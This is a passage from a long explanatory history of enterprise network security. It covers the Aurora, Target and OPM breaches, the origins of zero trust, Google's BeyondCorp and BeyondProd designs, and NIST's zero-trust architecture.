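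These changes reduced the intruder's reach, meaning the systems and data that someone can get to from a starting point, without altering any firewall rules or making a foothold less likely. But a 96% reduction still leaves a very large organisation exposed. At p = 0.001, about 198 of its machines would become footholds. If the sampled machines were typical, about 194 of those footholds would have let an intruder reach more than 1,000 other machines before the changes, and about eight would still do so afterwards. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that the number could fall to zero, because administrators with important duties have to log in somewhere.

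### Operation Aurora

Dunagan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attack of this kind on a large company's internal network. That December, Google found intruders who had spread through its own internal network. It announced on 12 January 2010 that it had lost some of its intellectual property in an attack originating in China, and that at least twenty other large companies had been targeted. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora.

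That April, John Markoff of the *New York Times*, citing a person with knowledge of Google's inquiry, reported that the intrusion began with an instant message to an employee in China. The employee clicked a link to a web page that gave the intruders control of the computer. McAfee found that the attackers were exploiting a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet patched. A packet filter could not have helped, because the employee's own browser had opened the connection.

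From that computer, according to Markoff, the intruders reached the machines of a group of developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then the group's source code repository. Google has not published the steps in between. McAfee studied the repository software that such companies used and found that the companies had done little to protect it from people already on the internal network.

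Markoff's source said the theft included code for the system that checks passwords across most of Google's services. The intruders do not appear to have taken any passwords, but they could take their time looking for flaws in the code. Google said the intruders had seen limited information, such as subject lines, from two Gmail accounts.

Officials publicly treated the case mainly as a diplomatic matter. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, called on China to investigate. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results, and its engineers began the work that became BeyondCorp.

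### Kindervag's zero trust

John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester, a research firm that advises corporate technology buyers, named the alternative "zero trust." *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), from ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, traces the term to his September 2010 report, *No More Chewy Centers*. That title recalls Cheswick's description of AT&T's network twenty years earlier.

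Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, argued that security staff should "stop trusting packets as if they were people". The address or user name in a packet may be false, and a correctly identified sender may still intend harm. He therefore wanted organisations to treat all traffic as untrusted, including traffic from inside their own networks. He recommended that they secure access to every resource regardless of location, which would often mean encrypting internal traffic. He also wanted them to apply least privilege strictly, and to inspect and log internal traffic as closely as external traffic.

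His main evidence concerned dishonest employees. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, which gave him access to the passwords of the bureaus' clients. A criminal ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up for the ring kept downloading reports until 2002, when one of the bureaus' clients noticed. The ring stole about 30,000 identities. Least privilege and cancelling passwords promptly would have limited this theft, but dividing up the network would have done little, because the ring used passwords that the bureaus accepted.

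Kindervag acknowledged a debt to the Jericho Forum, which wanted protection built into systems and data, but he put the protection in the network. He thought that adding controls to every application would not scale in a large organisation, whereas all of an application's traffic has to cross the network, where one set of tools can examine it. This partly conflicts with his call for encryption, which hides the contents of the traffic from those tools.

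*Build Security Into Your Network's DNA* (November 2010) describes Kindervag's design, which relies heavily on network segmentation. The central component is a "segmentation gateway", a fast device that combines a firewall with intrusion prevention, content filtering, access control and encryption. Each of its connections leads to a separate zone, which Kindervag called a "microcore and perimeter". The machines in a zone have similar functions, such as web servers, employees' computers or systems that hold card data. Traffic between zones must pass through the gateway, which sends a copy to a further zone for analysis. Administrators manage everything from one console. If somebody starts a database server in the web zone by mistake, it receives no database queries, because the gateway lets only web traffic into that zone.

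Kindervag's architecture is an early form of microsegmentation, which divides a network into very small zones with their own access rules. It would restrict lateral movement between zones, but machines within a zone share a switch and can exchange traffic without going through the gateway. An intruder on one employee's computer could still attack the others in the user zone. Bellovin's firewall on every machine was meant to prevent such attacks. A stolen credential would also work across zones wherever the gateway allowed that user and type of traffic. Kindervag had replaced the single trusted interior with many smaller zones, each behind its own perimeter. He described the architecture as theoretical and said that some of the technology did not exist yet.

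### Target

Segmentation should have contained a breach like Target's in 2013. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the breach from press accounts and outside experts because Target had not finished its own investigation.

Attackers entered Target's network through Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that had remote access for billing and project management. At least two months before the breach, they sent Fazio infected emails and stole its credentials. Target rarely required low-level contractors to use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to the password, such as a code sent to a phone.

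The attackers entered on 12 November, tested their software on a small number of tills, and had infected most of Target's tills by 30 November. The software copied card details from a till's memory just before the till sent them to the payment processor. How the attackers got from a contractor's login to the tills remains unknown. Investigators suspected that the billing portal was not fully isolated from the rest of the network, and that the attackers used a management program's default account.

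The attackers took details of some 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target learned of the theft from the US Justice Department on 12 December. Its security software had raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed the programs for sending the data out, but Target's staff did not act on them and had not allowed the software to delete suspicious files automatically. The alerts carried the generic label "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought frequent false alarms might explain the lack of response.

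Two months earlier, an assessor had certified that Target met the card industry's security standard. The Senate staff concluded that Target had failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. They also recommended stronger checks on contractors, better control of outgoing connections and attention to alarms.

The staff organised these lessons using the "kill chain", a framework from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an intrusion into seven steps. An attacker has to complete every step, so a defender needs to interrupt only one. This reverses the foothold calculation, in which the attacker needs only one success. The report lists four opportunities that Target missed. If Target had an independent 50% chance of taking each one, its chance of stopping the theft would have been 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. But independence is a poor assumption here too, since the same security team handled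 the alerts about the attackers' software and about where the data was going. Extra defences add less than the formula suggests when they depend on the same people.

### The Office of Personnel Management

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, including the background investigations behind security clearances. In March 2014 it learned from a third party that an intruder was in its network. Staff decided to watch the intruder before acting, and the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background files. Staff expelled the intruder on 27 May. They did not know that somebody had established another foothold on 7 May using a background-investigation contractor's OPM credentials, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016).

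By June the second intruder was connecting to sensitive servers and had probably reached the mainframe. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), using investigators' dates, reports that the intruder began stealing the background files on 3 July and continued into August. In October the intruder moved to an Interior Department data centre that held OPM's personnel records, then stole those records in December and fingerprint data in March 2015. The intruder had been in the network for more than eleven months when OPM alerted the government's cyber emergency team on 15 April 2015. A contractor had noticed traffic to opmsecurity.org, a domain registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name.

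The intruders stole 4.2 million personnel files, background information on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. Counting each person once, the breaches affected 22.1 million people. The victims cannot replace their fingerprints or personal histories the way Target's customers could replace their cards.

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that OPM could have prevented the breach, and that its leaders had ignored repeated recommendations from the agency's inspector general. It advised the government to shift its security efforts towards zero trust. Under the report's definition, as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Congress to Bureaucrats*, users inside a network deserve no more trust than those outside, and all traffic counts as a threat until authorised. This closely follows the definition Kindervag had proposed six years earlier at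 a firm of market analysts.

Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, wrote for Federal News Network that zero trust would have "profoundly limited" the attacker's movement. This is plausible, but OPM's intruder held genuine credentials and might have passed an identity check. The benefit would have come from least privilege, which could have confined the contractor's account to the files its work required, and from a new check before the intruder moved to Interior's data centre. Chaffetz also wrote that basic controls OPM was already required to have could have reduced or even prevented the theft. The case therefore supports limiting an intruder's reach, but it doesn't show whether that required a new model or only enforcement of the old rules. The committee's report was also partisan. Republican staff wrote it, and Robinson (2016) noted in *The final word on the OPM breach?* that the committee's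 Democrats rejected parts of it.

In *TechNewsWorld*, people at several security companies objected to the recommendation. Vishal Gupta of Seclore called zero trust "technical fundamentalism" and said it had high costs and was very inconvenient for users. Jacob Olcott of BitSight pointed out that the government could not necessarily apply it to its contractors' employees. That matters because the intruders at both Target and OPM used a contractor's credentials. An agency can't run its contractors' networks, but it can limit what their accounts can reach on its own network. Young-Sae Song of Arctic Wolf raised the harder problem that somebody has to hold "the keys to the kingdom", and no one can guarantee that an intruder will never take over that person's account. Even with stricter checks on every other user, the directory server and its administrators remain the most valuable targets in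 the network.

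## How Google replaced its trusted network: BeyondCorp, 2010 to 2023

After Operation Aurora, Google decided to stop relying on a trusted internal network. It replaced that network with BeyondCorp, which puts the company's internal applications on the public internet behind a shared checkpoint. Every request is allowed or denied there based on what Google knows about the user and the device. An employee in a Google office goes through the same checks as one in an airport. Google first described the system in 2014, when the migration was well under way, and in 2023 its engineers were still working on the cases that didn't fit.

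Google traces the project to Aurora, but convenience was also a motive. Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams write in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (2019) that by 2011 more and more employees were working from homes, hotels and buses. They needed a VPN, which was awkward on a phone. Some contractors worked in Google's offices but needed only a few of its systems. Employees also regularly brought compromised laptops inside the perimeter. Google wanted every employee to be able to work from an untrusted network without a VPN.

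### The parts of the system

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) advises companies to assume that an internal network is as dangerous as the public internet. Being connected to that network is then no reason to trust a request, so companies need other evidence of who sent it and from what machine.

The evidence about machines comes from an inventory with a record of every managed device, meaning one that Google bought and maintains. Only managed devices can open corporate applications. Each managed computer also has a certificate, and its private key is stored in a security chip where possible. The certificate identifies the computer so that the system can look up its record, but it doesn't grant access.

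Google had earlier given certificates only to trusted devices, so holding one was proof of trust. Ladenheim and King (2019) explain in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* that with this approach, if certificates last a year, a new security requirement can take a year to reach every machine, and a machine that doesn't meet it can only be cut off entirely. Google has since separated identity from trust, so it can change a requirement and re-evaluate every device at once.

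A program called the Trust Inferer reads a device's record and assigns the device a tier, and each application requires a minimum tier. A high tier might require an encrypted disk, the latest security patches, working management software and agreement among all the sources of data about the device, according to *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016). Google began with four tiers, but employees could not work out which one they needed, so it cut them to three: Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access.

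BeyondCorp gets its information about people from a database of users and groups, which Google's personnel systems update whenever somebody joins, changes jobs or leaves. A single sign-on system, which is one login page for all applications, checks the user's password and a second proof of identity, then issues a short-lived token. A login from an unfamiliar place may change the level of trust the system assigns to the user, but location alone never grants access.

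All requests go to the access proxy, a group of servers between users and applications. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google built it by extending the servers that already received traffic for its public websites. The proxy works much like the application gateways of the 1990s, but it stands in front of the applications and handles requests from insiders too.

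The access control engine decides whether the proxy should let a request through. Like a packet filter, it applies the first rule that matches, but its rules refer to people and devices instead of addresses and ports. Global rules, such as a ban on submitting source code from low-tier devices, cover every application. Other rules, such as a rule admitting outside vendors who belong to a particular group, cover a single application.

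The proxy then removes the user's login credentials from an approved request, so the application cannot reuse them. It passes the request to the application over an encrypted connection on which the two verify each other's identity. The application still makes decisions that depend on its own data, such as whether a user may change a particular record.

Google's offices still have a network, but an unprivileged one that connects only to the internet, a few basic services and the systems that configure employees' computers. When a laptop connects, the network equipment checks its certificate using the 802.1x standard and assigns it to this network. An unrecognised device goes to a guest network or to one for repairs.

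### One request, before and after a missed patch

Ward and Beyer give the example of an engineer with a Google laptop who wants to open codereview.corp.google.com, an application for reviewing source code. Suppose the engineer is in a café.

1. The browser looks up the name in DNS, the internet's public directory of addresses, and receives the address of the access proxy. It connects, and the laptop presents its certificate.
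2. The proxy does not recognise the user and redirects the browser to the single sign-on system.
3. The engineer enters a password and a second proof of identity. The system issues a token and sends the browser back to the proxy.
4. The access control engine checks that the user belongs to the engineering group and has a high enough trust level. It also checks that the laptop is a managed device in good standing and that its tier is high enough.
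5. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request to the application. If any check fails, the proxy refuses it.

The engine repeats step 4 for every request, so an engineer who passed a minute ago can fail on the next click.

Suppose the laptop misses the deadline for a critical patch. Software on the laptop reports its version to the inventory, and the Trust Inferer re-evaluates the device. It lowers the laptop to a state called Identified, meaning Google knows the machine but does not currently trust it (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018, *BeyondCorp*). This change usually reaches the proxy in less than a second, but it can take several minutes if the inventory has to poll the data source.

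When the engineer next clicks a link, the proxy refuses the request because the laptop's tier is now too low. The certificate and token are still valid, and the engineer still belongs to the right group. On a trusted office network, the same laptop could have kept its access to everything.

The refusal page links to a portal that explains the problem and how to fix it. The laptop can still reach the part of Google's software repository that holds the repair tools. Once the laptop has installed the patch and reported its new version, the Trust Inferer can restore the laptop's tier. For less urgent patches, Google allows a grace period before it reduces access.

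The same mechanism works for the whole company at once. When a serious flaw appeared in third-party plug-ins shipped with Google's Chrome browser, the security team wrote a global rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. Cittadini and colleagues report that the rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes. If a certificate's private key leaks, Google lowers the device's tier in the inventory instead of revoking the certificate. Even a thief who stole the key that signs all the certificates could not create a trusted device, because the inventory would have no record of it. This makes the inventory a valuable target, since anyone able to alter it could decide which devices Google trusts.

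A patch check cannot catch an attack on a flaw that has no patch yet, such as the one used in the Aurora attack. An intruder who controls a healthy laptop and its browser can make any request its owner could. King and colleagues recognise this when they call employees' devices "the new perimeter". BeyondCorp would still have limited such an intruder to the applications that employee could use, and the proxy would have logged each request.

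### Matching records to machines

By 2016 the device inventory drew on more than 15 sources, including purchasing and asset records, configuration tools, vulnerability scanners and network equipment. Osborn and colleagues report that it typically received about three million changes a day and had collected more than 80 terabytes of data in total. Google kept the history to audit devices and investigate incidents.

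The difficulty was that different sources identified the same laptop in different ways.

| Source | What it uses to identify a laptop |
| --- | --- |
| Asset management system | an asset number and the laptop's serial number |
| Store of disk-encryption keys | the hard drive's serial number |
| Certificate authority | a fingerprint of the certificate |
| Network equipment | the address of the network card |

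These records can't be linked to one laptop until a program running on it reports several of the identifiers together. Repairs can break that link. If a technician moves a drive from one laptop to another, the inventory may combine the two machines into a single record, and somebody may have to inspect the hardware to separate them. People also mistyped numbers when they entered new equipment. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (McDonald and Harl, 2019) adds that even serial numbers were not always unique, especially on virtual desktops, where users could choose their own.

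Such an error had mattered mainly to whoever kept track of equipment, but under BeyondCorp it could stop someone from working. Osborn and colleagues warned that a tiny fraction of bad records could lock out hundreds or thousands of employees. Google had several hundred thousand laptops, workstations and mobile devices. If it had 300,000 and half of one percent had mismatched records, 1,500 devices could lose access through no fault of their users. Errors that grant too much access are harder to notice because users don't complain about them. Tishbi and colleagues acknowledged that bad data could, in the worst case, make the company more vulnerable.

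Google audited its whole fleet of computers before it introduced BeyondCorp. It replaced typed inventory entries with barcode scans and suppliers' digital lists where it could, and it would not install an operating system on a new machine until the machine's record was correct. Each computer's certificate gave it one lasting identifier. If a certificate turned up on a second computer, the other identifiers would not match and the Trust Inferer would lower the trust tier.

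A faulty rule could be as disruptive as faulty data, because it might remove trust from thousands of healthy machines at once. Before enforcing a new rule, Google watched for 30 days to see how many people it would affect. Its engineers also ran invented device records through the live system to check that each was assigned the expected tier.

### Moving the company without stopping work

Google built the new network in its final form and moved devices to it as they became ready. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) says that tightening the old office network one application at a time would have been hard to coordinate and more likely to interrupt people's work.

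At first, the new policy changed almost nothing. The server that would later assign devices to networks started by copying the existing assignments, and it ran in an audit mode that compared its assignments with the old ones. Engineers let it take control when few differences remained. Access rules for applications also started by copying the old perimeter's rules. Introducing 802.1x everywhere still took years, and it took several more before the inventory could guide the assignments.

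Meanwhile, Google moved its applications behind the proxy. At first, each application was available directly in the office and through the VPN elsewhere. Next, people outside reached it through the proxy while people on the old office network still connected directly, and finally everyone used the proxy.

To find out what the new network would break, Google sampled traffic from every switch in the company and compared it with the new network's rules. This gave the engineers a ranked list of the traffic that would fail. They also found unauthorised traffic, as well as services that had supposedly been shut down but were still running for no clear reason.

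Samples could miss something that one employee did once a month, so Google also put a simulator on employees' machines. In logging mode, the simulator let all traffic through but recorded what the new network would block. A machine became a candidate for the new network if more than 99.9% of its traffic complied for 30 days in a row. If the figure was above 99.99%, the simulator could switch to enforcement mode and block traffic that didn't comply. If that stopped an employee's work, the employee could switch back to logging mode. After 30 successful days of enforcement, the inventory marked the machine as ready, and it could join the unprivileged network the next time it connected.

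Once most web applications were behind the proxy, this automatic process moved more than half of the fleet within a year. But it left every new machine on the privileged network until the simulator had examined it, and people who had not yet been moved could still adopt incompatible software. Google therefore made the new network the default for all devices, one office at a time, with exceptions for people whose jobs required software that did not yet work there.

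Google reduced VPN access in a similar way. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that found users who had gone 45 days without needing the VPN for anything BeyondCorp did not support, and warned them that their access would end in 30 days. Many new employees requested VPN access out of habit from earlier jobs until Google began explaining at orientation that they did not need it.

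### Software that did not fit, and plans for failure

The proxy was designed for web traffic, but some software used other protocols. Shared file servers, for example, used a protocol without adequate encryption or authentication. Google moved most of the files on them to local disks with cloud backup, or to Google Drive. Computer-aided design programs depended too heavily on the file servers for their files to be moved, so they needed special treatment. Peck and colleagues describe the usual solutions.

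| Type of software | Solution |
| --- | --- |
| Uses web protocols but cannot present a certificate | A small proxy on the user's own machine adds the certificate |
| Needs a single connection to one server | An encrypted tunnel carries the connection through an intermediate server |
| Uses many or unpredictable ports, or cannot tolerate delay | An encrypted tunnel captures the traffic and admits it only to the services that the program needs |

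Remote desktop software was especially sensitive to delay, so the proxy checks each session only when it begins, and the two computers then communicate directly. This keeps the software usable, but the engine does not evaluate each action during the session. Cittadini and colleagues compare the arrangement to Kerberos.

Google granted exceptions where no solution existed yet. Osborn and colleagues report that software enforced an owner and an expiry date for each exception, which put pressure on the people who ran the incompatible service rather than on those who used it. Google also opened some direct routes from the new network to essential services, provided each service had a concrete plan to comply.

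Relying on a central proxy created a new risk that a complete failure could cut support staff off from the tools they needed to repair it. Google kept local copies of the data used for access decisions and built ways to repair the proxy without going through it. A very small group of maintainers could replay a log of inventory changes to restore the last good state, or push emergency changes to the access policy. Gonçalves and O'Malley (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, thought some privileged networking would probably always be necessary to maintain the network and to provide access during outages.

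### BeyondProd: services that call one another

BeyondCorp controls how employees reach applications. Programs in Google's data centres also call one another, and Gonçalves and O'Malley note that this traffic does not necessarily use BeyondCorp. Google protects this traffic with a related design named BeyondProd.

According to Google Cloud, the company's software runs as many small services, each in a container, a package that can start on any suitable machine. Google launches several billion containers a week. A network address is therefore a poor way to identify the program running there, so a service has to prove its identity cryptographically to every service it calls.

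That identity also includes evidence of where the program came from. Before a service can run, an automated check confirms that a second engineer reviewed the code and that Google's own build system built the program. The machine must also pass a check of its startup software, including the firmware, before it can receive the keys that services use.

When someone opens their data in a Google product, the request first reaches the servers at the edge of Google's network, which pass it to the product's front-end service. That service confirms the user's identity with a central authentication service and receives a short-lived ticket. It then calls the storage service and includes the ticket. The storage service returns the data only if all of these conditions hold:

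- the front end has a valid certificate
- the front end has permission to call this service and present tickets
- the ticket is valid
- the user named in the ticket may see the data

Bellovin's distributed firewall covered only the first two conditions. Under BeyondProd, an intruder who takes over the front end still needs a valid ticket for each user whose data it requests. The intruder might collect tickets from people who use the service during the attack, but could not request every user's data.

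Google also kept the perimeter in BeyondProd. Edge servers still absorb floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service, which no identity check can prevent. Google introduced BeyondProd's controls as cautiously as BeyondCorp's. The check on a program's origin, for instance, at first only records violations, then blocks them once the service's owners have fixed the problems.

### The long tail

*BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) describes the cases that remained after the unprivileged network became the default. Some financial and physical security work depended on software that could not use the proxy because it could not easily present a certificate, needed direct connections to many servers, or accepted requests only from listed addresses. Other programs had no official support and had worked only because the old network let almost everything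 through. The article concludes that wherever a network grants privileges, systems and users will come to depend on them.

Exceptions had also outlasted their purpose. Full-time employees could grant themselves one by choosing from a list of known incompatible tasks. Everyone on the new network could still connect directly to printers, to the remote-login service SSH, and to the chat servers that engineers used in emergencies. So many people relied on these direct connections that it was often hard to find one executive to take responsibility for them.

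After the first successful rollout, management support waned. Work on the difficult cases was underfunded, and Google shut down the analysis that had identified incompatible traffic. The exempt groups, some with thousands of members, kept growing, and the BeyondCorp team understood their needs less well over time. The 2023 article recommends that exceptions should at least expire and require renewal. Osborn and colleagues had described expiry dates as standard practice seven years earlier, so the practice had probably lapsed or had never covered every type of exception. King and colleagues warned in 2018 that an exception renewed forever means the control is not working.

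The COVID-19 pandemic forced Google to compromise. The privileged network existed only in its offices, so when they closed, teams that depended on it turned to the VPN that Google had been trying to retire. Google then withdrew these teams' access to the privileged network and kept them on the VPN after they returned. A VPN still grants access based on the network, but each type of traffic permitted on this one had a known owner, and new software could not come to rely on open access unnoticed.

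Google also built a "microsegmented VPN", which connects each user only to a fixed set of servers and uses BeyondCorp's access decisions. It works with equipment that cannot run extra software. Google closed the three direct routes by moving to a cloud printing service, building an SSH proxy, and moving the chat servers behind the access proxy.

By June 2023 Google had moved its employees off the privileged office network, but some specialised work still ran over the ordinary VPN. Gonçalves and colleagues also had reservations about the newer tunnels, because a tunnel often reveals much less about its traffic than a web proxy, which can inspect individual requests. A company that relies heavily on tunnels may come to trust the tunnel network as it once trusted the office network.

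### Whether other companies could copy it

In *BeyondCorp Weekly 48*, a newsletter from the access-software company ScaleFT, Dwyer (2018) noted that much of an online debate about BeyondCorp was about whether it could work outside Google. There were good reasons to doubt that it could. Most of Google's internal applications were websites that ran on standard, central systems, and the company already had a list of them. Moving one behind the proxy often meant only changing its DNS entry. Google also made its own browser and front-end servers and could write its own tunnels, and its leadership supported the project from early on.

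The engineers conceded part of this. Peck and colleagues called Google "somewhat unique" in its preference for web applications, and Cittadini and colleagues described their proxy as specific to Google's infrastructure. But Osborn and colleagues considered the principles and processes "within the reach of other organizations", and Peck and colleagues said that organisations of any size could adopt the lessons if the right people backed the effort.

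The reply is convincing about the principles, but less so about the effort involved. MIT had run Kerberos on an untrusted network in the 1980s without Google's software. Google's own difficult cases are the best evidence about effort, because an established company may run mostly bought-in desktop programs and old servers. Even with a large engineering staff, Google had not finished dealing with such software in 2023. A small company that rents web applications might have an easier time than Google because it has fewer devices to track and little old software to replace.

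Assembling the parts was also a problem. In CRN's *Google Cloud Unveils New BeyondCorp Zero Trust Security Platform*, Orion Hindawi, co-founder of the security company Tanium, said that customers had been combining products from as many as ten suppliers, and that the vast majority of companies could not even keep the combination working. Hindawi had a product to promote alongside Google's. Google also had a commercial interest, since it was selling access tools based on BeyondCorp by 2017, when Peck and colleagues made their claim about organisations of any size.

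### What Google measured

Google measured disruption much more carefully than security. Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp at first accounted for 0.8% of the issues Google's technical support handled, and later for 0.3%, even as the rollout expanded. They also report that it caused 30% fewer support issues than similar large changes at the company, but they do not name those changes. These are Google's own figures, but support tickets are a fairly direct record of how often employees needed help.

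Escobedo and colleagues mention about 12 million refusal pages a day for web traffic alone. With 300,000 devices, that would be 40 refusals per device per day, far more than employees would tolerate, so most of them probably came from automated requests or from strangers probing a proxy that anyone on the internet can contact.

The evidence for the financial benefit is weaker. Peck and colleagues say that the productivity gains from easier remote access "easily outweigh" the cost of building BeyondCorp, but they base this on "rough estimates" and don't publish figures for either the gains or the cost.

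The papers' claims about security are mostly assertions. Osborn and colleagues believed that BeyondCorp had substantially improved Google's protection, and reported that more of the company's devices had the latest patches. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Google executives Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) call the internal adoption a success that has kept users safer, but give no figures. The 30-minute response to the browser flaw is a measurement of how fast the system can act, but it comes from a single incident. None of the BeyondCorp papers compares the number of intrusions, or how far an intruder could have spread, before and after the change. The Heat-ray study had already shown in 2009 that it was possible to compare how far an intruder could spread.

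## Zero trust becomes a standard and a government requirement, 2018 to 2025

Google's papers described a system designed around one company's software, while security firms were selling many different products as "zero trust". US agencies that wanted to follow the House Oversight Committee's 2016 advice needed a common definition. The council of federal chief information officers took up the problem in 2018, and NIST published a first draft of *Zero Trust Architecture* in 2019.

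The final version, Special Publication 800-207, came out in August 2020. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request, on the assumption that an intruder is already on the network. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds intrusion, a presidential order required every federal agency to plan for zero trust.

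### The seven tenets

Many earlier definitions had described zero trust as getting rid of firewalls. Rose and colleagues instead listed what a design should include. In plain words, their seven tenets are:

1. Everything that stores data or does computing is a resource to protect. This covers rented cloud software, small sensors and, if the organisation chooses, employees' own phones.
2. All communication needs protection wherever it travels. A request from a desk in the office has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
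3. Permission covers one resource for one session, and gives only the access that the task needs.
4. The rules take account of current conditions, such as who is asking, with which program and device, and sometimes the time, the place or the user's recent behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of every device and does not trust a device merely because it owns it.
6. The system checks identity and permission before granting access, and keeps checking during the session.
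7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

Little of this was new. Saltzer and Schroeder had proposed least privilege and complete mediation in 1975. Rose and colleagues credit the Jericho Forum, Kindervag, and "black core", an earlier Defense Department plan to secure individual transactions instead of the perimeter.

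NIST also presents the tenets as ideals that an organisation may not fully achieve. Its definition of zero trust refers to decisions about each request, but the third tenet lets a system rely on a check made "sometime recently". A system that checks an employee at 9 a.m. and leaves the session open until evening might satisfy the third tenet, though not the sixth.

### How the system answers a request

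In NIST's design, a policy decision point determines whether to allow a request, and a separate policy enforcement point in the request's path carries out the decision. NIST took both terms from XACML, the language for access rules that Bleech had wanted software makers to adopt. At Google, the access control engine makes the decision and the access proxy enforces it.

The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which then issues any credentials the session needs and instructs the enforcement point to open or close the connection. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, objected that this division adds no value and can cause confusion, and some products combine the two parts. The division is still useful for thinking about attacks, because an intruder could either take over the engine and change its decisions or take over the administrator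 and open connections that the engine never approved.

Suppose an employee uses a company laptop to open the personnel database.

1. A small program on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The engine consults its information about the employee, the laptop and the database, and makes a decision.
3. If the answer is yes, the administrator gives the laptop and a gateway in front of the database the details they need to connect, such as an address and a session key.
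4. The laptop and the gateway open an encrypted connection. The administrator can close it later if the session times out or a security alert arrives.

The components that make access decisions communicate over a separate channel from the one that carries employees' work. Engineers call this part of the system the control plane. It includes the identity, policy and key-issuing systems that every access decision depends on.

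NIST calls the area behind the enforcement point the implicit trust zone, where the system makes no further checks. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed security can walk around. In the example above, the zone contains one database. If the same gateway protected 50 databases, an employee with permission for one might be able to see the other 49. NIST therefore recommends placing enforcement points as close to each resource as possible.

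### The trust algorithm

The policy engine decides by means of a trust algorithm, which combines five kinds of information.

| Input | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The request | which database the user wants, and which version of the software is asking |
| Records of people and programs | the user's permissions and the result of the login check |
| Records of devices | whether the laptop has the patches it should have |
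| Requirements of the resource | a second proof of identity, or no connections from abroad |
| Threat intelligence | reports of new software flaws or of malicious software in circulation |

A criteria-based algorithm allows a request only if it meets every condition on a list. A score-based algorithm weights each piece of evidence, adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold.

The imaginary company from the firewall example could protect its accounts system either way. Its criteria might be a two-factor login, a company laptop and current patches. Its scoring system might use the points below and require a total above 75. Three requests then come from an accountant's login.

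| Evidence | Points | Company laptop in the office, one patch missing | Company laptop abroad at 3 a.m. | Accountant's own computer at home, midday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-factor login | 40 | yes | yes | yes |
| Company laptop | 20 | yes | yes | no |
| Current patches | 10 | no | yes | yes |
| Inside the country | 15 | yes | no | yes |
| Office hours | 15 | yes | no | yes |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
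| **Decision by score** | | **allow** | **refuse** | **allow** |
| **Decision by criteria** | | **refuse** | **allow** | **refuse** |

The two methods disagree about all three requests. The company could add location and working hours to its criteria, but it would then lock out an accountant who travels. Scoring lets strong evidence make up for a small failing such as one missing patch. It also lets in a computer that the company does not manage, which the person who chose the weights may not have intended. A score can also lead to partial access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. Rose and colleagues expect organisations to need a period of tuning, because early settings will refuse some requests that they should allow.

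NIST also distinguishes "singular" algorithms, which evaluate each request alone, from "contextual" ones, which also take the user's recent requests into account. In NIST's example, someone in a personnel department normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the account suddenly requests more than 100, a contextual algorithm can raise an alert, while a singular one can't detect the change because it evaluates each permitted request separately.

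This requires the engine to log everyone's behaviour, and the engine may interrupt honest employees on unusual days. A patient intruder could also stay within the normal range. An intruder who took 25 records a day would have 6,250 after 250 working days.

### Three approaches to building it

NIST describes three ways to build a zero-trust system and expects a full design to use elements of all of them.

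| Approach | How it restricts access | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhanced identity governance | Devices can join the network, but each resource opens only to identities with permission | An intruder can still explore the network and flood it with traffic |
| Microsegmentation | A gateway or a firewall on the machine itself guards each resource or small group | Administrators must keep reconfiguring the guards as threats and work change |
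| Software-defined perimeter | A controller sets up a path through the network only after the engine approves a request | The usual version needs software on every user's device |

Suppose an intruder controls a receptionist's laptop and wants to reach the payroll server. With identity governance alone, the intruder can find the server but cannot log in with the receptionist's account. A bug in the server's login program might still let the intruder in, which was Bellovin's reason for keeping firewalls. With microsegmentation, the gateway drops the traffic before it reaches that program. With a software-defined perimeter, the laptop has no path to the server and may not be able to detect it. None of these would stop an intruder who had taken over a payroll clerk's account and laptop and used them as the clerk normally does.

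Old systems and personal devices require compromises. A database that cannot work with its own gateway may have to share one with a whole data centre, which enlarges the implicit trust zone. Employees can use their own phones through a web portal without installing anything, but the organisation can then examine a phone only when it connects.

### The threats NIST listed

Rose and colleagues devote a chapter to ways their design could fail. The most serious failures involve the control plane. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules might make an unapproved change or a mistake that disrupts the whole organisation. An intruder who takes over the policy administrator could give a hostile device access to protected resources. NIST recommends monitoring both components closely and logging and auditing every change to their settings.

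The control plane can also fail without an intruder inside it. Resources cannot connect to one another without the policy administrator, so a flood of traffic or a cloud provider's mistake that takes it offline could stop an organisation's work. Running copies of it in several places reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

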